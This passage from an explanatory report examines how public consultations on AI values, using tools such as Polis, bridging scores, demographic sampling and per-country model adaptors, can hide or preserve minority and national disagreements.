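Clusters built from a few dozen votes can also hide views particular to one country. Suppose 1,000 people from around the world fall into two equal groups, each with ten Rwandans. They vote on whether an AI should present all views of historical events with equal respect. All 20 Rwandans object, because the rule would cover denial of the 1994 genocide, and 90% of everyone else agrees. The Rwandans' objections lower support in each group only from 90% to about 88%, and the product of the two from 0.81 to 0.78, so the statement still passes easily.

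Polis does offer a remedy, since a Rwandan can submit a statement that an AI should never treat genocide denial as a legitimate view. Many people elsewhere would probably support it once they read it. But Gelauff points out that the software may rarely show a statement again if the first few people pass on it, and people tend to pass on matters they know little about. In his open-ended conversations, the median participant voted on only 15% of the available statements.

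The lowest-support rule works with demographic groups as well as clusters, so the organiser can instead treat each country as a group, but this requires far more participants. A thousand people from 60 countries is about 17 per country. If true support for a statement were exactly 80% everywhere, there would still be a 90% chance that at least one country's sample showed less than 60%, and the rule would then reject the statement because of who happened to answer.

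When a conflict is known to follow nationality, researchers can bring the two sides together directly. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applied the Community Notes method to votes by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The peacebuilders had already chosen to work with the other side, so statements that both groups accept may not bridge the divide between the two publics.

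### Who takes part

None of these consultations has used a globally representative sample. OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the forum that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with six companies in November 2025 drew 503 people from India and the United States.

*The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) scores how closely participants in the Global Dialogues match the world's population, where 1 is a perfect match. The dialogues score above 0.97 for gender and about 0.83 for continent. They score only 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age, which means about two-thirds of the sample would have to be in different groups to match the population. The paper lists about 1,000 participants in each of seven rounds, while the Collective Intelligence Project reports a total of more than 10,000 in six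 rounds. The two totals may cover different events.

A more representative sample would not solve everything, because people seem to agree more easily about countries other than their own. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), participants from countries including Brazil, India and the United Kingdom judged scenarios set at home and abroad. They agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. The study suggests that people see more variety in their own group and apply simpler ideas to unfamiliar ones. A global panel could therefore agree on a view of, say, arranged marriage in India that Indians don't share.

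### Conflicts without a bridging answer

When two camps cannot agree on an answer to a question, they may still agree on how to handle it, as happened in Cairo. Suppose 80% of one camp and 10% of the other want a chatbot to say that abortion is acceptable, and the figures are reversed for saying it is wrong. Multiplying the two camps' shares gives each statement a score of 0.08. If 70% of each camp would accept a chatbot that explains both positions, that statement wins with a score of 0.49.

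This works for a chatbot, but a court or a hospital has to choose between the options. When no option gets enough support in both camps, the default stays in place, and someone chose that default too. For example, a misleading post on X stays up without a note, and a chatbot keeps the behaviour its developer gave it.

Others object to seeking consensus at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher it is named after. On Volpe's reading, Habermas did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus. People may leave a good discussion still disagreeing but with a better understanding of why, and a system trained to maximise approval would count that discussion as a failure.

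### Keeping several answers

Other methods preserve disagreement. Polis shows where groups differ as well as where they agree. *Habermolt* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a slate of statements that represents opinions in proportion to their support. On a slate of five, a view shared by a fifth of the participants should get one place, even if everyone else rejects it. People may prefer this approach. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory than by one from Polis.

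Developers can also train separate versions of a model. *PLURAL* (2026) collected preferences from several countries to train one adaptor per country, which adjusts a shared model to that country's answers. This would preserve the Rwandans' objection, but it would give every Rwandan the same version. A developer could instead use the Community Alignment dataset to look for groups that span countries. OpenAI has said future work could define several defaults, each reflecting a different set of values.

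Hitzig and colleagues' two datasets show that a single list of agreed criteria can leave out things some participants wanted. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the reply to explain the Islamic context, and others wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The core version left out both criteria, but it included a neutral tone and a mention of how polygyny affects gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants.

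The core version nevertheless predicted people's preferences as well as the full one. It ordered 76% of pairs of replies the same way as the crowd's average ranking, and the full version ordered 75% that way. But an average ranking already plays down minority preferences, so this test could hardly have detected whether the core version had lost them. Both versions predicted only a little over 60% of individual participants' choices between two replies, compared with 50% for guessing.
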